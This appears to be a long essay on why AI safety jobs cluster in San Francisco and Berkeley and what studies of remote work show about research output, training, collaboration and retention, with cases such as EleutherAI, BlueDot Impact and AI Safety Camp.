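While Lightcone was offering free desks in Berkeley, Anthropic was hiring people to work in its office across the bay in San Francisco. Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings from the city, founded the company in 2021 with several other former OpenAI employees to train AI models and study how to make them safe. Late that year, a commenter on an online post urging engineers to join safety teams asked whether Anthropic hired remotely. An employee replied that it was "not impossible" but looked unlikely for the foreseeable future. Anthropic sponsored visas, and people who didn't want to move could try Cohere, another AI company, whose safety team welcomed remote staff. When another reader pointed out that Anthropic's job listings didn't make this clear, the employee confirmed that the company required people to work in person and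 promised to add this to the listings in the new year.

Other employers were more flexible. A few months earlier, MIRI had decided to put less emphasis on working from Berkeley. Replies to *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?*, a LessWrong question from about the same period, mentioned the Fund for Alignment Research (later FAR.AI), which was hiring contractors to help academic researchers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose software team worked remotely by default. But Anthropic soon outgrew them all, so its rules affected many more people.

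### How many days in the office?

Anthropic later relaxed its rule. In a January 2026 job notice, *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models*, the company expected all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, and more for some roles. It labeled this role "Remote-Friendly (Travel Required)".

A researcher who had to be in the office a quarter of the time could live in Denver and fly to San Francisco for one week in four, or 13 times a year. If each trip cost $1,500 for flights and a hotel, the total would be $19,500 a year, less than 6% of the job's minimum salary of $340,000. People on such salaries can afford to live far from the office, provided their families can put up with the absences.

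In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising a job on its agent safety team, which works to prevent AI agents from causing serious unintended harm. OpenAI's listing *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* places the job in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office and help with relocation. Someone living in Denver would have to fly in every week, and most people would rather move.

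OpenAI's rule also does more than Anthropic's to bring colleagues together. In a five-day week, two OpenAI researchers who each come in for three days must share at least one of them (3 + 3 − 5 = 1). If they choose their days at random, they share 1.8 on average. Two Anthropic researchers who each come in for one week in four and choose their weeks independently would overlap in one week out of sixteen on average, or about three weeks a year. Anthropic's minimum therefore does little for collaboration unless teams plan their visits together or most people come in far more often than required.

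Google DeepMind hires for safety work in both Britain and the United States. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertised a job in London in July, and in August the company advertised the same role in San Francisco and the Silicon Valley city of Mountain View.

Some people in the field thought employers were losing good candidates by requiring them to live in a few expensive cities. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, a post from around early 2023, argued that moving to the Bay Area was a huge risk for some people, because living there was expensive and leaving home could destroy nearly all their social capital. It urged funders to create remote research jobs for them. The financial argument is weak for someone with an offer from OpenAI, which listed the agent safety job at $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, though that person would still leave friends behind. The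 financial argument applies much better to people who move before finding work or who live on small grants.

Even 80,000 Hours, which moved back to Britain in 2019, now prefers to hire in the big hubs. In a 2026 advert on the jobs site Escape the City, it sought someone to manage its database of candidates, preferably based in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It would consider remote applicants whose hours overlapped with both California and central Europe. The salary was $182,000 to $211,000 in the Bay Area and $139,000 to $162,000 for remote staff elsewhere in the United States. The extra 30% or so may only cover Bay Area rents, but it removes one of the main reasons for living somewhere cheaper.

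### Anthropic on Howard Street

Anthropic's leases show how quickly it grew. In January 2026 it leased all of 300 Howard Street, a downtown tower. SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease for Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026) reports a 13-year lease for 420,000 square feet. DivcoWest (2026), one of the landlords, puts the tower at 466,000 square feet and adds a small historic building nearby.

| Building | Space | Arrangement |
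|---|---|---|
| 500 Howard Street | 240,000 sq ft | headquarters in 2026, first sublet and then leased directly |
| 300 Howard Street | 420,000 to 466,000 sq ft | whole tower, with a move planned for 2027 |
| 342 Howard Street | 18,000 sq ft | whole building |
| 400 Howard Street | three floors | added in spring 2026 |
| 405 Howard Street | 350 desks | short lease until the new headquarters is ready |

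The property-data company CoStar reported the leases at 400, 405 and 500 Howard Street in April. CRE Daily's *Office Leasing Surges With Anthropic Expansion* puts Anthropic's total downtown space at more than 900,000 square feet, about 85 times the size of MIRI's old Berkeley office and 30 times that of Lighthaven. In October, Anthropic was considering a two-storey industrial building in the Mission district for a research laboratory, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic傳擴大發展 租用米慎區工業建築* (2026). The building, about two miles from the headquarters, would add 100,000 square feet.

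At 200 square feet a person, the downtown offices have room for about 4,500 people. The entire field of AI safety, including non-technical work, had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers worldwide in 2025. Most people in these offices will therefore be doing other work, such as building or selling software, so the leases are a poor guide to how many safety researchers are in the city, and job listings are a better one.

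### Where are the safety jobs?

Around March 2023, a LessWrong commenter counted the AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board by city. Of the 112 listings, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London, and 35 (31%) were remote or elsewhere. "San Francisco" probably included Berkeley, because the board's filter treats the whole Bay Area as one location.

The board has grown since then, and a 2024 snapshot lists 264 AI safety and policy roles. Across all the causes 80,000 Hours covers, including nuclear security and animal welfare, 164 of 897 roles were in Washington, 134 in the Bay Area and 106 in London. The two counts can't show whether the Bay Area's share of safety jobs fell, because the 2024 city figures also include many jobs in other causes.

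In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed the regions where each employer hired and, for many employers, the number of open roles. For AI safety and policy employers, the listed numbers add up to 274 open roles.

| Where the employer hires | Open roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US West Coast only | 94 | 34% |
| US West Coast and elsewhere | 85 | 31% |
| UK only | 49 | 18% |
| US East Coast only | 15 | 5% |
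| Remote only | 15 | 5% |
| Other combinations, or no region | 16 | 6% |

The West Coast's share would be 34% if none of the 85 roles in the second row were there, and 65% if all of them were. That row includes 26 policy fellowships at American think tanks and in government, many of which are probably in Washington. If none of those are on the West Coast, the upper figure falls to 56%. Even the range of 34% to 65% is uncertain, because the tags describe employers, not individual jobs. For example, some of Anthropic's 39 roles may be in New York, and the board counts Google DeepMind's 28 as British even though the company also recruits safety engineers in California. The total also includes some government jobs and fellowships in biosecurity and nuclear policy.

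These figures are too rough to show whether the Bay Area's share of safety jobs has risen or fallen since 2023. They do suggest that the number of jobs there has grown, since even the 94 roles in the first row are about 50% more than the 61 counted in 2023. But the field also grew elsewhere, and California may only have kept pace. The EA Surveys are consistent with this, since the Bay Area's share of respondents was no higher in 2024 than in 2020.

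AI companies also post only a minority of the advertised jobs in AI safety. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety and security postings from the same board, up to March 2026. Only 645 of them, about 18%, came from AI companies, including 253 from Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute alone had 215. Nearly half of the companies' postings called for information security skills, more than called for research skills, which means many of their safety jobs involve protecting computer systems.

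Postings are an imperfect measure of jobs because one advert can fill several positions and some employers hire without advertising. A large company that fills ten positions from one advert would count the same as a nonprofit hiring its first assistant. The true share of safety staff who work at AI companies could therefore be well above 18%.

### Why San Francisco and not Berkeley?

The shift toward San Francisco is much clearer within the Bay Area. Of the 94 roles at employers hiring only on the West Coast, 67 were at Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco. The other 27 were at Constellation, Redwood Research and the training programme MATS, all in Berkeley. In September 2020, a commenter listed four organisations that kept the community in the area, and only OpenAI was in San Francisco. The other three were in Berkeley.

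AI companies drew safety work back toward San Francisco mostly without anyone moving across the bay. Constellation and Lighthaven kept Berkeley busy, but the employers that grew fastest had started in San Francisco. Anthropic's reasons for starting there were partly personal. Daniela Amodei told SFist that she and her brother "were born and raised in San Francisco" and that so much of the company's story had unfolded there. MIRI and CFAR had drawn people to Berkeley in the same way, because they were already based there.

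Downtown San Francisco also had space, because technology companies had left large offices empty during the pandemic. An AI company adding hundreds of thousands of square feet in a year could take over entire towers there, while Berkeley probably did not have room for expansion on that scale.

Investors have started to follow AI companies to San Francisco. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, signed a 12-year lease in 2026 for a new headquarters a few blocks from Anthropic's, though it is keeping an office in Silicon Valley. The Real Deal's *Major Anthropic backer ditches Silicon Valley HQ for downtown SF* describes the move as part of a growing cluster of AI companies. Anthropic is now important enough for a funder to move closer to it, whereas in 2019 Raymond Arnold had argued that organisations needed to be near the billionaires who funded them.

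The independent safety organisations have been slower to move to San Francisco. Mox, a venue there with shared offices and events, wrote in a planning note for 2026 that it wanted to introduce AI company employees to other people working on safety. It was also considering whether to build an "independent counterweight to labs". But few safety organisations had offices at Mox, partly because they were in Berkeley. The founders had hoped that company employees would drop in on evenings and weekends, and they admitted that this wasn't going well. Mox's building on Mission Street was large, fairly central and relatively cheap, but it was in a run-down area and too far to walk from many of the companies.

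Mox was therefore wondering whether to move or open a second site. One attraction was that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, was considering offices very close to the major AI companies in the Financial District. METR had reason to be near them, since its work depends on those companies and some of its staff now work inside Anthropic.

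METR does not seem to have moved. It was still hiring for Berkeley in August 2026, and its job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* requires technical staff to work from the Berkeley office three to five days a week. METR's *Careers* page listed no city in November, but it offered help with relocation and described in-person trials of about two days for many candidates.

METR's rule is at least as strict as OpenAI's, and it may be stricter than it used to be. METR's 2024 notice, *Technical Recruiter*, asked for a minimum of only one to three days a week in the office, though that job was in recruitment and METR already preferred someone who would come in every day. Visas give foreign applicants another reason to work from the office. METR says in the 2026 notice that it can probably sponsor H-1B visas, exempt from the annual limit, for people who want to work in person.

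The companies also affect pay in Berkeley, because a nonprofit that needs engineers OpenAI would also hire has to offer similar salaries. METR offered $286,000 to $503,000 for the 2026 job, a range that overlaps almost completely with OpenAI's for agent safety.

For many people, the shift across the bay changes where they spend the day more than where they live. The train from downtown Berkeley to the Financial District takes about half an hour, so a researcher can work at Anthropic and keep a room in a Berkeley group house. But it is much harder to drop in on a friend at lunch from across the bay, and METR would gain that kind of contact by moving.

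### What brought people back?

The return to the Bay Area first required vaccines, which let people see their friends again by the summer of 2021. Without that, a Berkeley group house or a San Francisco office would have had little to offer. But vaccines made every other city more attractive too, so they can't explain why safety work in particular gathered around San Francisco. London's share of effective altruists recovered between 2020 and 2022, while the Bay Area's stayed down.

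Philanthropy mattered more in Berkeley, where donors paid for the Lightcone Offices. The offices gave people a place to work and a reason to visit before most of the AI companies were large. But philanthropy was probably not the main cause, because hiring did not slump after FTX collapsed in November 2022. The number of AI-related roles on the 80,000 Hours board rose throughout 2023.

Philanthropy may have remained a cause, because FTX was never the field's only donor. Open Philanthropy gave $40 million to technical safety research in 2024 and expected to give more than $130 million in 2025. For most of 2023 and 2024, nonprofits, which depend heavily on such grants, also posted more of the jobs on the board than companies or governments did.

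The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 best fits the later growth. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the organization's job board added an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%, and then set a record in January 2025. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some of the rise may come from its getting better at finding jobs. Investment figures, which do not have this problem, also surged. Venture-backed companies in San Francisco raised $169 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, much of it because of OpenAI and Anthropic.

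But the boom came too late to explain why the work was in the Bay Area to begin with. Anthropic already insisted on in-person work in 2021. In about March 2023, roughly four months after ChatGPT came out, the Bay Area already had more than half of the board's safety listings, and few employers could have chosen a new city in that time. The boom enlarged companies already in San Francisco, which then hired near their existing offices.

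AI companies also brought in many people who had never lived in the San Francisco area. The safety field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. By mingyuan's estimates, about 225 rationalists left Berkeley during the lockdowns. Even if all of them had come back and taken safety jobs after 2022, they would have filled less than a third of the 700 new positions. The jobs and meeting places can fairly be said to have returned, but most of the workers were probably new.

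The same growth now gives some of them a reason to live elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic leased a 16-storey building in Manhattan. The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026) puts it at 466,000 square feet, about 31 times the size of the company's previous New York office. The company planned to double its staff in the city to 1,000, according to ABC Color's *IA* (2026). Anthropic's attendance rule applies to any of its offices, so a researcher whose team allows it can meet the 25% minimum entirely in New York.

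## What do studies of remote work show about research?

No AI safety organisation has published a controlled comparison of in-person and remote work, so the best evidence comes from technology companies and universities. Working apart seems to reduce experienced people's routine output only slightly. It affects beginners more, and it makes strangers less likely to start working together. It is harder to tell whether distance also leads to worse ideas, because people choose which projects to do with distant colleagues.

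### Routine output

In the strongest experiment, people who spent two days a week at home performed as well as those who came in every day. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, describe a randomised trial with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. From August 2021 to January 2022, engineering, marketing and finance staff born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in five days a week. Assigning people by birthday should have made the two groups alike in other respects.

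Managers gave both groups similar grades in four half-yearly reviews and promoted them at similar rates. Review scores for qualities such as innovation and leadership also showed no clear difference. Among the trial's 653 computer engineers, the two groups wrote about the same amount of code. In the first review, the average grades differed by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Given the margin of error, a true difference of more than about 0.14 points is unlikely.

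The trial has two limits. Trip.com extended the policy to everyone when the experiment ended, so the later reviews mostly compare people working under the same rules. The company also randomised individuals rather than whole teams, so on Wednesdays and Fridays up to half of a typical team was at home, and those in the office had fewer colleagues to talk to. If these absences hurt everyone equally, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

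Results for fully remote work are more mixed. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) cites an earlier experiment at a Chinese travel agency, in which performance rose by 13% when people worked from home, and a 7% rise among workers at an American retailer. But Bloom and his co-authors say that studies of fully remote staff, mostly in call centres, data entry and helpdesks, often find losses.

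Software engineers may write more code when they sit apart. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied a large American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some of its teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. When the offices closed, everyone worked apart, but only the teams that had shared a building lost much contact. Comparing how the two kinds of team changed therefore gives an estimate of the effect of sitting together.

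By this comparison, losing nearby teammates raised an engineer's output by 0.48 programs (self-contained changes to the code) a month. Engineers typically wrote about two a month. While the offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, and the gap disappeared after the offices closed. The senior engineers had probably been spending that time helping their colleagues.

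### Training juniors

Engineers at the retailer had to have their code reviewed before it went live, which left a written record of who helped whom. Emanuel and colleagues analysed 174,014 review comments on the work of 1,055 engineers between August 2019 and December 2020. While the offices were open, engineers on teams in a single building received 1.92 more comments per program than those on split teams. After the closure the gap was only 0.57. The effect of proximity is the difference between the two gaps:

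$$1.92 - 0.57 = 1.35 \text{ comments per program}$$

Comparing each engineer with their own earlier record raises the estimate to 1.47 comments, or 18.3%. The change came entirely from teammates' comments. If the teams that sat together had simply been doing work that needed more review before the pandemic, comments from other colleagues would probably have shifted in the same way, but they did not. Engineers new to the company lost about two comments per program. Women lost 3.7, and men lost about one.

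The evidence on whether more comments improve code comes from the return to the office, because the retailer's measures of code quality begin after the offices closed. Once the company asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teams were all based in one city were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. Across the company, 3.5% of programs had such a bug. The benefit was largest for the newest engineers. People who had sat with their teams before the pandemic also wrote code with fewer bugs while everyone was at home, which suggests that they had learned something lasting.

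Engineers on teams split by a ten-minute walk received no more feedback than those on teams spread across the country. When just one member of a team was in another building, the teammates who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback. Most teams had a rule that if one person joined a meeting by video, everybody did, so the teammates who sat together lost the conversations before and after it.

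The study covers one company, which did not assign teams to buildings at random, although whether a team sat together often depended on whether a nearby desk was free when somebody joined. Some findings also changed between versions. The version Emanuel and colleagues released in 2023 reported that proximity reduced pay rises in the short run and increased them later, while the 2026 version finds similar total pay for both kinds of team. The result on feedback is more secure because several different comparisons support it.

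The losses at the retailer are consistent with the lack of losses at Trip.com. The retailer's engineers had worked there for an average of 1.4 years before the closure, compared with 6.4 years for the Trip.com staff, who also still shared an office three days a week. People who already know their job and see their colleagues on most days have less to lose from working at home the rest of the week.

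Much older evidence from universities also suggests that beginners depend more on the people around them. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists in 1933 to test whether good colleagues make researchers more productive. Studying the dismissals avoids a common problem with such comparisons, which is that strong researchers choose strong departments. In records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger found no evidence that losing local colleagues, even outstanding ones, made the scientists who stayed less productive.

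An earlier abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, whereas professors depended strongly on good co-authors but not on their department. According to Clarivate, students at departments that lost staff had worse job prospects and were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal.

Losing a professor to dismissal is much worse for students than having a supervisor who moves to another city and still answers email, so remote supervision probably does less harm than Waldinger found for students. The absence of a local effect on established scientists is more surprising because they had no video calls to fall back on. But that finding is about people who happened to work in the same department, so separating two people in the middle of a joint project could still do harm.

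### New ideas

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav ran a well-known experiment on idea generation at a telecommunications company. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at sites in five countries, paired them at random, and had each pair invent product ideas either face to face or by video. The pairs in the same room came up with more ideas and more creative ones. But pairs on video were just as good at choosing which idea to pursue, and Scientific American reports that the quality of the final choice did not differ. Having fewer ideas to choose from may not hurt a company that develops only the one it selects.

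Brucks told Medical Xpress (2022) that people are most creative when they are "unfocused and free", and recommended turning off the camera while thinking of ideas. She also told CORDIS that practice with video calls would probably not remove the effect, because it appeared both in the laboratory and among people at work. The researchers had to discard results from engineers in Poland because the coffee and cookies in their hotel conference room distracted them.

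Random pairing makes this good evidence about a single brainstorming task, but researchers usually choose their collaborators, work on a problem for months, and can think alone between calls. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that remote work should help people have ideas because they can concentrate without interruptions. Both effects could be real if people develop ideas alone and use calls to exchange them.

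To see what happens over whole projects, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, examined about 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 onwards. *Nature* published the study in 2023. It measures whether a piece of work replaced what came before it or built on it, using a score from −1 to 1:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

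Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number that cite both, and *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number that cite the sources but not the work. If the three numbers are 6, 2 and 12, the score is (6 − 2) / 20, or 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero. Lin and his co-authors call any work with a positive score disruptive.

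| | Same city | Different cities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, raw figures (over 600 km apart) | 28% | 22% | 6 points |
| Papers, with controls | 20.4% | 19.5% | 0.9 points |
| Patents, raw figures (over 600 km apart) | 67% | 55% | 12 points |
| Patents, with controls | 58.2% | 56.5% | 1.7 points |

After controlling for factors including team size, field, period and the individual author, remote teams' papers are only about 4% less likely to be disruptive, in relative terms, and their patents about 3% less likely. The gap shrinks partly because this comparison counts any team spread over two or more cities as remote, even if its members are less than 600 km apart. Still, most of the raw gap seems to reflect differences between the teams and their work.

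### Who works with distant colleagues?

Researchers tend to look for collaborators in other cities when a project needs something they can't find locally, such as a rare technique or a large dataset. Such projects often extend an established line of work. Two people with a strange idea and no funding are more likely to start in an office they already share. Papers by distant teams would then be less disruptive on average, even if distance itself had no effect.

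A simple example can reproduce the whole raw gap for papers. Suppose that 40% of exploratory projects and 20% of ordinary ones turn out to be disruptive, wherever the team members live. If 40% of local projects are exploratory but only 10% of remote ones are, then:

$$\text{local: } 0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

$$\text{remote: } 0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 22\%$$

In this example, moving a remote team into one building would change nothing. Controlling for the author, by comparing a scientist's local papers with their remote ones, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a scientist can still keep the exploratory projects for colleagues nearby.

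The same difficulty affects the study's evidence on who does what. Using contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals, Lin and colleagues found that the same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when they were on local teams and 51% when they were on remote ones. They think unfinished ideas are harder to develop from a distance, but a distant colleague may also join after the idea exists because somebody needs help with the analysis. Less-cited researchers were particularly unlikely to help conceive research with highly cited co-authors on remote teams, which would put beginners at a disadvantage if distance caused it.

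Papers by distant teams also received more citations in their first five years, so anyone who judges research by citations could use the same data to argue for remote work.

A better test follows the same people before and after they separate. Chen and colleagues did this with teams that published together in more than one year. They counted a team as distributed when its members belonged to different institutions, and work as disruptive when its disruption score was in the top tenth. Across all teams, distributed ones were 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work. When the same team became distributed, the likelihood fell by only 0.6 points from about 10%, although the drop grew to more than 2 points by the fourth year.

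Collaborators don't separate at random either. A student may graduate and take a job elsewhere, and the old team's next papers may be minor follow-ups to the thesis. The study finds that teams become less disruptive the longer they publish together, and its result holds after controlling for this. But no such control can account for everything else that changes when somebody moves.

The effect was negative until 2010 and turned positive after 2015, a change Chen and his co-authors attribute to better tools such as video calls and shared documents. Lin and his co-authors, who used the same database, found a penalty in every period. Carl Frey worked on both studies, but they define remote teams and disruption differently. The newest papers also had the least time to collect citations. The direction of the effect in recent years is therefore unsettled, and any remaining penalty is probably small.

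### New acquaintances

Distance does more to stop people from meeting than to stop them from working together afterwards. The best evidence comes from the Jussieu university campus in Paris, where the authorities began moving laboratories around in 1997 while they removed asbestos from the buildings. The moves often came at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to go. Catalini (2018) used them in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* to study what happened when laboratories gained or lost neighbours.

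Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. The effect came mostly from pairs that worked on different subjects, whose researchers were less likely to meet at conferences. When the moves separated neighbouring laboratories, Catalini found no significant change in how often they collaborated, but their research became less similar and their joint work became less likely to be highly cited.

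The result for separated laboratories is less certain than the one for new neighbours. The moves separated 248 pairs of laboratories. Before the moves, pairs in the same building averaged 0.034 joint papers a year, so 248 pairs would produce only about eight a year, which makes a moderate decline hard to detect. The moves were also short, as no two laboratories were more than about 450 metres apart.

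In *Proximity*, Clancy reviews studies of longer distances that have similar results. Mathematicians are more likely to cite people who live nearby, but in data from the early 2000s onwards, this effect disappears once the researchers account for who knows whom. Another study, of 126,000 papers in three scientific fields, found no consistent penalty for distant co-authors within the United States. However, most of the co-authors had first met while they were near each other, often as colleagues or as student and adviser.

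Catalini cites a trial by Boudreau and others at one university, in which a 90-minute session in the same room made two scientists 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. A short visit could therefore provide some of the benefit of sharing a building, at least for people already looking for collaborators.

Remote work can also weaken existing links between groups. Yang, Holtz and colleagues, in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, used Microsoft's sudden closure of its offices to study communication inside the company. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, they followed about 61,000 employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020. People in different parts of the company talked to each other less, and employees had fewer real-time conversations. The study did not measure the quality of people's work,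 and it covers only the first months of the pandemic, when people had many other reasons to behave differently.

Together these studies suggest that existing friendships can sustain a scattered community for some time. Collaborators who met in Berkeley before 2020 could probably keep working together after moving, while newcomers would have trouble finding their first collaborators. The damage would appear gradually, as old projects ended and fewer new ones replaced them.

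### Staff retention

Hybrid work's clearest benefit is in retention. In the Trip.com trial, 7.2% of the people who had to come in every day left within six months, compared with 4.8% of those who could work from home two days a week. This is a reduction of one third, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference to nearly five percentage points. Among women, 9.2% of the office group left, compared with 4.2% of the hybrid group. Managers left at about the same rate in both groups.

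The control group was probably not quitting in protest, since staff in the same divisions had left at a higher rate before the experiment. *A systematic review of the research on telework and organizational economic performance* also links voluntary remote work with lower staff turnover. That evidence applies less to people whose employers make them work from home against their wishes.

Keeping people together can make them more attractive to other employers. During the office closures at the American retailer, 1.2% of the engineers who had previously sat with their teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. The engineers who had sat together had apparently become more employable through training that their old employer paid for. People under 29 also made up a smaller share of the retailer's new engineers during the closures, at less than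 a third compared with more than half when the offices were open.

A company loses out when it trains people who then leave. But a donor who wants the whole AI safety field to improve might be willing to fund that training, provided the trainees move to another safety organisation.

### How far do these results apply to small safety teams?

Of these findings, the ones on training probably apply best to AI safety. Safety engineers write and review code much as the retailer's engineers do, and many are new because the field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. They are closer in experience to the retailer's engineers than to Trip.com's, though someone new to AI safety may have spent a decade in another kind of research.

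Mixing office and remote work is also harder for a small organisation. If one member of a team of four works elsewhere and every meeting moves online, the three in the office lose some of the benefit of sitting together. At a large company they could turn to others in the building, but a small nonprofit may have nobody else who understands the problem. It might do better to have everyone come in on the same days, or to plan the work so that nobody needs to come in.

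Attendance rules matter mainly because they affect how often colleagues are in the office together. After the retailer's three-day rule took effect, engineers on teams based in one place were near 27% of their teammates on an average weekday, compared with 13% for engineers on scattered teams. Even this modest difference was associated with fewer bugs. Anthropic researchers who came in only for the required minimum and didn't coordinate their days would see less of each other than even the scattered teams did.

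Living in the same city differs from sharing an office. Lin and his co-authors would count a team split between two universities in Pittsburgh as local. At the retailer, however, a ten-minute walk was enough to remove the advantage in feedback. Living in the same region may therefore do little for the joint project of two colleagues who work on opposite sides of San Francisco Bay. They can still meet each other's friends at dinner, and the Paris results suggest that people from different subjects gain most from such encounters. But neighbours still need a reason to work together, and Ben Pace saw few new projects start among strangers at the Lightcone Offices.

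Studies of ideas are the hardest to apply. Months spent by a safety team checking somebody else's claim that a model is safe could be extremely useful and still score badly on a measure that rewards replacing earlier work. In a company review, a manager can grade the past half-year's work but may not know for years whether a line of research was worth pursuing. The finding of no difference in innovation scores at Trip.com is therefore weak evidence about research on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

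Safety organisations could keep better records, but most are too small to settle the question alone. Even with 1,612 people, the Trip.com trial only just detected a one-third fall in departures. At the same rates, an organisation with 30 staff would expect to lose 2.2 people in six months if everyone came in daily and 1.4 if they could work from home twice a week. One person leaving to have a baby or start a company would hide the difference.

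## Which AI safety work has been done well at a distance?

Several AI safety organisations have worked remotely for years, and their papers, budgets and alumni provide some evidence of how well it worked. The evidence is clearest for open research and introductory teaching. For theory and forecasting, it consists of little more than job adverts.

### Open research on a chat server

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. Its members wanted to build a freely available equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and they worked in their spare time. Within two years they released an 800-gigabyte collection of training text called the Pile, a language-model testing program that many other groups adopted, and a series of models. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest public English-language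 model when it came out in early 2022.

EleutherAI's members did nearly all of this in writing, using voice only for a few reading groups and regular chats. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe in *EleutherAI* how a project usually began with one member running a few experiments alone. If the results looked promising, that member recruited volunteers, asked for a share of the group's computing power and often opened a public channel for the project. People in other time zones could catch up by reading the channel, and newcomers could search years of old discussions. The organisers also report, anecdotally, that some people with no research experience were leading projects within weeks.

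The clear first goal probably helped. Anyone could compare a new model with GPT-3's published results, so volunteers who had never met didn't need to agree on much else. Strangers on this server trained models together, and by early 2023 three groups had left to start their own organisations, including the alignment company Conjecture. By contrast, Ben Pace saw few projects start among strangers at the Lightcone Offices.

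The method also had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest or delivered work late, and outsiders could publish an idea from the public channels without giving credit. Members could review a model before releasing it but could not vet every conversation for dangerous information, which was a more serious problem for safety research.

EleutherAI's leaders blamed their biggest difficulty on a lack of paid time, not on distance. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* reports that the group produced 28 papers in 18 months, but that many core members had left because few people could keep up research on top of a 40-hour job. The group became a nonprofit institute in early 2023, with more than 20 regular contributors working full-time, and kept its Discord server. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and has produced more than 200 papers.

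Its recent work includes *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study with the British government's AI Security Institute. It tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes the model harder to misuse, even after someone tampers with it. The acknowledgements include thanks to one person specifically for coordinating between the two organisations, which takes more work when colleagues can't sort things out in person.

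The example of EleutherAI is also subject to survivorship bias, because similar projects that failed left fewer papers behind. Scotti warns in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that management problems often outweigh the benefits of such volunteer projects, because contributors differ so much in skill and background. EleutherAI now asks people who are still learning about AI research mainly to observe.

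### Teaching beginners online

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and now runs free online courses in which small groups read and discuss the same material. The best documented is its 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 450 people applied, 342 received places, and the course cost about £440 per student to run.

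Only 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted. Two years later, after checking online profiles and surveying alumni, BlueDot counted 123 who were doing so roughly full-time, or 36%. Most of the additional 105 had already hoped to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. If all 20 count, the cost per extra person was:

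$$\frac{342 \times £440}{20} \approx £7{,}500$$

This is cheap even if the true number was much lower, which it could well have been. ChatGPT came out between the application and the follow-up and drew many people towards AI, and some of the 20 might have changed careers anyway. BlueDot also didn't know in 2022 who was attending the sessions or doing the reading, so it can't compare people who finished the course with people who dropped out early.

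Online courses have since become much easier to run. In 2022, logistics took one employee three months of full-time work, but BlueDot Impact later automated most of them and reduced the work to about a fifth of a job. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses. BlueDot advertises that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. That would be 2,500 people if it applied to all 10,000, but BlueDot estimates on the same page that only "a few thousand" people in total are working to make AI go well. The 25% must therefore cover a narrower group of graduates or rely on a generous definition of impact.

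BlueDot Impact's *About us* also describes in-person programmes that give people "the context and connections needed to get started". Most of the organisation's 20 staff are in San Francisco and London, and it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

### Mentored research

Supervising a first research project from a distance is harder than leading a reading group, because the student needs feedback on work that may be going wrong in an unfamiliar way. AI Safety Camp has supervised such projects online for several years, putting newcomers into small teams, each with a mentor and a project. The 2026 camp ran online for three months.

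Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, traced the careers of 101 people from three camps held entirely online. After the camp, 21 of them who had never published AI research did so, on topics unrelated to their camp project. Arb excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. BlueDot's 20 people are a similar share of its class (5.8%), but the two organisations counted different things.

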